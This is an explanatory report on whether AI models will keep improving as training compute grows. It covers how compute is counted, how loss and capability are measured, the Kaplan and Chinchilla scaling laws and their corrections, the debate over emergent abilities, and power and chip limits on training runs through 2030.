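# Compute scaling over the next few years: will AI keep improving without a single breakthrough?

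## What is being scaled, and how is improvement measured?

Compute scaling means improving AI models by using more computation, mostly in training. The models are mainly large language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. For years, each generation took far more computation than the last. In a conversation excerpted in *GPT 4.5*, members of the team that built that model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, say that by their convention each whole number in the GPT series stood for a hundredfold increase. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports about the same factor, except for GPT-5.

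If the largest training runs grow by another factor of a hundred or more, and nobody makes a discovery that transforms the field, will models keep getting better? How much will they improve, and will they reach superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks? Answering these questions requires a unit of computation, measures of improvement, and a way to distinguish a transforming discovery from ordinary progress.

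### Counting computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train one model. These numbers are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude.

For a language model, a short rule gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

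N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. D is the number of tokens in the training text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Predicting a token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about twice as much computation, or 4 FLOP. The rule ignores some operations, notably those that relate tokens to one another across long passages. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for those N counts only the active parameters.

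By the rule, training a model with 500 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick for AI hardware, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large training run. At that speed, 25,000 of them would need about 104 days. A run a hundred times larger would take 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 18 times the largest known run in Epoch AI's overview, xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

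The example is close to what a leading developer does. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that most of its frontier models have taken no more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, but that the largest may have taken more.

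### Where the computation goes

Developers spend compute on a model in three places. The first is pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and the training process adjusts its parameters after each batch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, regards this stage as the source of a model's intelligence and says that most other techniques make use of what pretraining has produced.

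Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Raschka (2026) gives a slightly different account in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, in which pretraining supplies knowledge and later training lets the model access it. This report counts RL as training compute, although the 6ND rule fits it poorly because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating them can take much of the compute.

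Inference is the use of a finished model. It requires only the prediction part of the work done in training, about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the example model would use 10¹² FLOP per token. A reasoning model, which RL has trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers, might produce 10,000 tokens for one hard question. That takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but the total becomes large across millions of users. Once the model has handled 90 trillion tokens, three times the length of its training text, inference has used as much compute as pretraining. Inference compute also complicates comparisons between models, since a longer chain of working can raise a score with no change in training compute.

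One training run uses only a small part of the hardware its developer owns or rents. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for scaling experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and other development work. The 10% share covers one company in one year, and it is rough because Epoch AI combined reports of OpenAI's total spending with its own cost estimate for each released model. Epoch AI also estimates, from OpenAI's disclosed electric power capacity, that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. If all of that hardware could work together at the speed assumed above, it would finish the example run in a day and a half.

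A company's total compute can grow enormously while the compute used in its individual training runs does not. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even as data centre construction continued. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its annualised spending therefore rose about ninetyfold, yet most of its 2026 models were trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or less.

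Algorithmic progress also complicates measurement, because it lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. Nesov's reply gives an example in which he guesses both the original compute and the saving. If Claude Fable 5 needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods found since then give a threefold saving, then 10²⁶ FLOP would now produce a model of the same level. Measured from Fable 5's date, the new run has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. However, nobody can measure effective compute directly. Researchers infer the efficiency gain from performance, so the claim that performance rises with effective compute is partly true by construction.

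### Pretraining loss

Pretraining has a natural score, which is how well the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model assigns these (invented) probabilities to the words that actually come next:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.20 | 1.61 |
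| I really like | chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The last column is the model's surprise at each token. It would be zero for a token that the model had predicted with certainty, and it grows as the probability shrinks. The average of the three values, 3.07, is the pretraining loss on this sentence. In general, for a text of T predicted tokens,

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Researchers also call this loss cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 21.5, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 21 or 22 equally likely tokens. A better model that doubled all three probabilities would have a loss of 2.38 and a perplexity of 10.8. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) takes the logarithm to base 2, which expresses the loss in bits. The first model's 3.07 becomes 4.43 bits per token, the smallest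 size to which the sentence can be compressed using the model's predictions. This is why Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as the same thing.

Real measurements use much longer texts, which have to be new to the model because it could otherwise score well by having memorised them. OpenAI tests on its own internal code, which the GPT-4.5 team considered the best held-out text it had because they knew the code had never been public.

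Loss is useful to developers because they can forecast it. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs, predict the loss of a planned model from its size, data and compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes two defects of loss as a measure of ability. It covers only pretraining, so it misses everything that RL adds. It is also hard to compare across developers, because their models train on different data and split text into tokens differently. For example, if another model treated "really like" in the sentence above as one token and gave the whole sentence the same probability, the total surprise of 9.21 would be spread over two tokens instead of three, and the loss would be 4.61.

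Even with better accounting, we could not tell from a loss of 2.38 whether a model can debug a program. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Raschka, looking at the same OpenAI figures, finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks perceived real-world performance. Both can be right, because a correlation observed afterwards may not have been enough to predict a particular skill in advance.

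### Two measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, into one score per model. This is necessary because a single benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly every question correctly, and because old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. The ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method from the scoring of human exams, to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together on a common scale, even when some models haven't taken some tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, adds that Anthropic has applied it to a mix of public and internal benchmarks.

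Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a closely related index of mathematics tests. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, one more unit of ability raises that chance to 73% and a second unit raises it to 88%, so equal gains in ability do not produce equal gains in test scores.

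These raw units are hard to interpret, so Epoch AI rescales them to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between a leading model from June 2024 and a leading model from August 2025. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126 (90% interval 121 to 130), and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162 (159 to 166). The 36-point gap between them is much larger than the uncertainty in either score, but a lead of a point or two between rival models may be noise.

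The other measure, the time horizon, is expressed in human working time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may finish a task in minutes, but the task is one that takes a skilled person an hour. Because the model has only even odds of success at that length, it cannot be relied on for such tasks.

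METR's early time horizon measurements ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference of between ten and eleven doublings. An extra minute is a large improvement at the bottom of that range but a negligible one at the top, so analysts count in doublings, and Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before fitting a trend.

### What would count as a breakthrough

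Almost any advance can be called a breakthrough, so the word needs a testable definition. Here it means one identifiable new method that moves performance well off its earlier trend.

Epoch AI's study of acceleration tested for the break by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of the record and scoring how well each predicted later models. It then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process, mainly comparing predictions up to six months ahead. On three of four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

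Attributing the break to one method is harder. Within the same few months, developers made heavier use of RL and spent more compute on inference, and models began to write out their reasoning. Epoch AI treats these changes as correlated but not strictly identical, and whether they amount to one method is a matter of judgement. There is even less evidence about the cause in a second example. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits OpenAI's published losses with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that month and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The fit dates a change but does not identify its cause. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

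AI can also improve through many small gains rather than a single breakthrough. Raschka expects some of the coming gains in pretraining to come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. Small gains compound, so two dozen improvements of 10% each would multiply effective compute by 9.8. If they arrive at a steady rate, the trend stays straight and no single improvement is visible in it. If developers start finding them faster, the trend bends upwards without a breakthrough, so a bend alone doesn't prove that one has occurred. A straight trend doesn't rule out breakthroughs either, because it may already include the effects of past ones. In that case, extending the trend assumes that more will follow.

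### Three separate claims

Arguments about scaling tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that compute will grow, which depends on chips, electricity and money. The second is that performance will rise, which depends on what models do with the compute. Performance can rise even when compute does not, at least for single runs. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 150 on the ECI, compared with 138 for GPT-4.5. The third claim is that performance will reach superintelligence, and a rising curve supports it only if someone can say where on the curve that threshold lies. The ECI's scale is fixed by two AI models and has no reference point for the best human experts. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024 is strong evidence of improvement, but it cannot by itself give a date for superintelligence.

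## What does ten times more training compute buy?

Much of the confidence that more compute will improve models comes from scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of text. They found that loss follows a power law, which means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. When the developer divides compute well between parameters and tokens, their formula is

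loss ∝ C^(−0.050)

where C is training compute. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.050), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the largest scales they tried, although they noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero. Later researchers replaced the constants, but arguments about scaling still use power laws of this kind.

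### Why the early large models were too large

A developer can use more training compute to add parameters, train on more text, or both. Kaplan and colleagues recommended mostly adding parameters. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute, so ten times more compute calls for 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is less than two tokens per parameter.

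This advice was wrong, partly because of how the experiments set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually raise the learning rate during a short warm-up and then lower it until the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for nearly all their runs, lowering the rate over about 130 billion tokens. After 10 billion tokens, a model on this schedule still had a high learning rate, so its loss was worse than in a run planned to end there. This made short runs look worse than they should have, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, think contributed to the preference for large models.

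Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with more than 900 runs. They reproduced the error and corrected the suspected causes one after another. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size started at 0.84, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues found before adjusting it to 0.73. Counting the compute used by the model's final layer lowered the exponent to 0.71, and a shorter warm-up lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning rate's decline to each run's length, as Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed, lowered it only to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with no decline in the learning rate.

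The fixed schedule distorted the result mostly through its warm-up, which was so long that small models needed extra text just to get past it. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, argue that much of the error arose because Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

### The Chinchilla formula

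Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that as compute increases, model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate. Ten times more compute then calls for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and most of that gain came from using the same compute to train a smaller model on more text.

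They also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect predictor. Someone who writes "I really like" may continue with "chocolate" or "cheese", and no model can be certain which. The other two terms add up to the reducible loss. A/N^α is the loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares parameters to the aperture of a telescope and training text to its exposure time. Increasing either reveals finer detail, but the best image requires both.

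The published constants were also wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
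| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |

The original fitting software had stopped too early, because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. Rounding in the published text made the fit even worse. But the correction supports their main advice. The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which matches Chinchilla's own design and the results of their other two methods, while the original constants imply about 70.

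Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio if only training compute matters. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the documentation for an open model, notes that a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it costs less to run.

### Three tenfold steps

To find what compute buys, we need the lowest loss that the formula allows for each budget. Because C = 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, at C/(6N). Substituting this into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

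αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, making the model 1% larger and the text 1% shorter would reduce one penalty by as much as it increased the other. The condition keeps the two penalties in a fixed proportion, so N^α has to grow at the same rate as D^β. Combining that with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Both penalties then shrink with the same power of compute, and so does their sum:

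L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected constants, the exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136 = 0.178. Since 10^(−0.178) is 0.66, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. With the original constants, the exponent is 0.155 and each increase removes 30%. The table applies the corrected formula to three tenfold increases.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from previous row |
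|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.143 | 1.960 | |
| 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.048 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.032 |
| 10²⁷ | 0.042 | 1.859 | 0.021 |

Each step removes a third of a smaller remainder, so the absolute gain shrinks. A fourth step, to 10²⁸ FLOP, would lower the loss by only 0.014. Across the table, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by about 5% and perplexity from 7.1 to 6.4. These figures apply to the text and methods of the 2022 experiments, so they don't predict the losses of today's commercial models, which use different data and better methods.

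Kaplan and colleagues' law gives a much larger fall in loss, 11% for a tenfold increase in compute. Their formula leaves out the irreducible term, E, which makes little difference for small models. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the reducible loss is still 0.74, and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a fall of about 10% in total loss for a tenfold increase. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it gives 2.4%. A formula without E can therefore fit small runs well but greatly overestimate the improvement from scaling up large ones.

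Nobody knows exactly how close current models are to the floor, because E can't be measured directly. The two estimates of E in the table of constants differ by 0.12, more than the 0.10 gained from a thousandfold increase in compute.

### From loss to finished tasks

A 5% fall in loss can matter because many useful tasks require a long series of correct steps, and small gains in reliability compound. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the task with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.5% per step, the probability is about 61%.

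| Error rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

The error rate halves in every row, but the chance of success stays near zero at first, then climbs quickly, and finally levels off. The right-hand column alone could make it look as if the model had suddenly acquired an ability. Halving the error rate also doubles the length of task the model can manage. A model that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that is 99.5% reliable has the same chance of finishing 138. This is one reason why steady improvement could produce regular doublings of the time horizon.

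If each tenfold increase in compute cut the error rate per step by a third, as it does with reducible loss, the first increase would raise the chance of success from 37% to 51%, and the second would raise it to 64%. But no scaling law guarantees that errors on a given task fall in proportion to the loss. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most of the improvement might come from tokens unrelated to the task. The example also assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one, so a model that checks its work could do considerably better.

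### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP.

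Another of their examples shows that scores that stay flat as compute grows can still rise later. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest versions of GPT-3 and Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the cause was the model's architecture or its training objective. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, without the changes they had suggested.

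Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps come from the choice of metric. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains their argument with the score xⁿ. If x rises smoothly and n is large, the score stays near zero and then shoots up, as in the 100-step example. A metric that gives partial credit would show steady progress. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they also found no emergence on most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. It adds that they produced artificial jumps in image models through their experimental design.

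Wei and colleagues had already found some support for this view. On six emergent tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved at scales where the scores were still flat. But they considered the explanation incomplete because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, where the score depends on a single choice. The 2025 survey raises a similar objection, that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show discontinuities after the metric is changed.

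*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) objects that a smooth metric may improve for reasons unrelated to the ability. One of the metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues used is the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities, where lower is better. On a four-option test with the correct answers spread evenly, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Du and colleagues instead compared models by their pretraining loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their conclusion that abilities appear once the loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when continuous metrics are used.

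Chance in training can also create or hide a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained the same models repeatedly with different random seeds and tested whether they could add longer numbers than they had practised on. At many model sizes, the results fell into a high group and a low group. Progress across model sizes looked smooth if every model landed in the same group, but looked like a breakthrough if the results crossed from the low group to the high one. Developers can usually afford to train their largest models only once, so they cannot easily tell whether chance has created or hidden a jump.

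Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the jumps, but that is only limited help to someone planning for the next model. Users care whether a program runs or a proof is correct, and scores on those measures can still rise abruptly. A smooth metric helps forecast such a rise only if researchers already know how it relates to success on complete tasks.

### How well can researchers forecast test scores?

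*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study of how loss relates to test scores. Performance followed the expected straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale, or jumped.

The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On a conversational question-answering test, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner with loss measured on ordinary web pages, while models trained on another seemed to improve sooner with loss measured on computer code. The 39% comes from a strict count, though, in which an S-shaped curve like the one in the 100-step example is a failure even if its cause is perfectly regular.

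Researchers at Apple reached a more optimistic conclusion a few months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They predicted accuracy Q directly from compute, without using the loss:

−ln Q = A/C^α

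where A and α are constants fitted separately to each benchmark. The 100-step task would follow nearly the same formula if the error rate per step fell as a power law, because −ln Q is then close to 100 times the error rate. They fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the worst, on mathematical word problems, was 5.6.

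This is a good result over a short distance, since 6.7 times is less than tenfold. Krajewski and colleagues also excluded from the fit any run that scored less than five points above random guessing, so their method forecasts how an ability grows after it has appeared, but not when it will appear. They kept the mixture of training data fixed for these forecasts, which may explain part of the disagreement with Lourie and colleagues. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. Rival developers do not share their data, so this pattern is more useful within a company than between companies.

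In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the best models perform with a given amount of pretraining compute. They combined results for about 5,000 existing models with their own tests of more than 2,000 others. On each of six benchmarks, they found that the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute follows an S-shaped curve as compute rises by factors of ten. They fitted the curve to older models and checked it on newer ones.

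On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult competition mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so something other than pretraining compute was raising their scores. Zhang and colleagues made this check only at levels of compute that both the older and newer models covered. The check shows that the relation was fairly stable over time on most of the tests, but not that it continues at larger scales.

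In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models, using 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP each, to study how gaps in performance between kinds of text change with scale. They point out that a clean overall trend can hide large differences because it averages over groups that behave differently. A developer may therefore predict the next model's loss accurately without knowing which abilities it will have.

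### Beyond the tested range

The forecast of the loss may also be wrong. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of training runs in the usual way. For each set, they then searched for other constants that matched the observed losses at least as well, and extrapolated all of these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Even with the same data, the fits gave different estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss, by a factor of 14 in one set of runs and by up to 146 in another.

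Some of this disagreement comes from poor fitting, which Mlodozeniec and Frei can reduce with an algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal fit. But even in an artificial example where two sets of constants both came within 1% of the smallest possible fitting error, their predictions still differed by a factor of 75.

Power laws can nevertheless hold over long extrapolations. Hoffmann and colleagues ran one of their three sets of experiments at budgets of no more than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, then confirmed the resulting advice by training Chinchilla with about 190 times that budget. Will Held and the Marin Community, who developed Delphi, reported a 300-fold extrapolation in "Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit" (2026). Even so, a developer with only the small runs may be unable to tell which of several good fits is the right one.

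Hoffmann and colleagues were cautious about their extrapolation. They had only two comparable models at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and they saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute budgets than a power law implies. All their runs used less than one full pass through the available text, so their formula doesn't cover models that have to train on the same data more than once. This matters for larger runs because, by one of their projections, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times as many as Chinchilla used.

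## How much further can training compute grow by 2030?

A run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use 26 times as much compute as Grok 4, the largest known run, but at the historical growth rate, training runs would reach that size in two to two and a half years. The compute used in the largest runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned. Over five years, that rate multiplies compute by about 1,000 to 3,000. Few technologies have grown so fast. Mobile phone adoption doubled each year at its peak in the 1980s, and human genome sequencing grew by a factor of 3.3 a year at its peak, according to a 2024 Epoch AI analysis.

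It is hard to tell whether the runs of 2026 kept to this trend, because developers rarely publish their training compute. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Fourfold growth a year from there gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, which is about what Grok 4 took when xAI released it that month. By December 2026 the trend reaches 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, seven times Grok 4, and no known run comes close. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that many of Anthropic's 2026 models took far less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

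A lack of hardware doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which could perform about 5.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. But a run on the trend line would have occupied about 60% of them, and OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

In the best-known estimate, from 2024, Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which itself used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. If Grok 4 is still the largest run, compute has to grow 4.5-fold a year for four years to reach that scale.

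"Feasible" here means technically possible, whether or not anyone chooses to pay for it. Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and latency separately. It estimated the 2030 supply of each and the largest training run that supply would allow, assuming that one developer can obtain only part of the power and chips.

### Power

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs up to 1,700 watts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but three changes should reduce the power it needs by a factor of 24. Chips should be about four times more efficient by 2030, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic should double efficiency again, and runs should last three times longer, which spreads the energy over more time. The run would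 therefore need about 200 times the power of Llama's cluster, or 6 gigawatts (GW).

That is a small part of the 477 GW that the United States generated on average in 2023, but it is a lot for one customer. All US data centres together used about 20 GW in 2024, and even an aluminium smelter rarely needs much more than 1 GW. Epoch AI expected single campuses to reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030, enough for runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

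A developer could get more power by spreading a training run over several sites. At 15% growth a year, US data centre capacity would rise from about 40 GW in 2024 to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company held a third of that and put 80% of its share into one run, the run would have about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty in each step, Epoch AI estimated 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

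Distance between the sites would not prevent this, because they have to exchange results only once per batch of text, and signals take just 110 milliseconds to travel even an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. The volume of data is a bigger problem. One of the best network switches of 2024 would need about five seconds per exchange for a model with 16 trillion parameters, which would limit a 300-day run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. But companies can install many switches in parallel, and Epoch AI calculated that the connections likely to exist by 2030 would support at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

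Developers could also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power supply for a cluster would cost about 40% as much as its chips, and that gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. New transmission lines take longer, typically about ten years, and the average wait to connect a new plant to the grid has reached five years.

So far, developers have found power quickly. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened its Colossus data centre in August 2024, according to *AI scaling*, Epoch AI's running collection of its findings. That is growth of 3.3 times a year, slightly slower than the trend in training runs. Colossus opened with about 100,000 H100s, so at this rate the largest site would have the equivalent of 17 million by the end of 2028, enough for about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

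The trend probably can't last that long. At an H100's power consumption, such a site would need 29 GW. If efficiency keeps improving by 28% a year, the rate behind the fourfold gain above, the site would still need 10 GW, twice the power of the largest campus that Epoch AI thought likely by 2030. Unless chips improve faster than before or developers find exceptional sites, growth at single sites will have to slow. In its 2025 report, Epoch AI expects developers to spread large workloads over more and more sites for this reason.

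### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need nearly 20 million H100 equivalents. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024.

The shortage was mainly in high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC joins stacks of that memory to processors to make an AI chip. The processors took up only about 5% of TSMC's capacity on the relevant production lines. Epoch AI projected that chip output would grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with recent growth in packaging. In its median projection, one developer could devote 100 million H100 equivalents to a single training run by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The range was 20 million to 400 million, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

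Production has kept up with this projection. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This rate includes improvements in each chip as well as growth in the number of chips, so it fits a projection in which that number at most doubles each year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google. Their computing power equals that of 2 million H100s, about as many as analysts had expected Nvidia to ship in all of 2024.

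The share of this hardware that one developer can use for training is less certain. Epoch AI assumed a single lab would own between 10% and 40% of the world's AI chips. But it reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, an average of 7% to 10% each.

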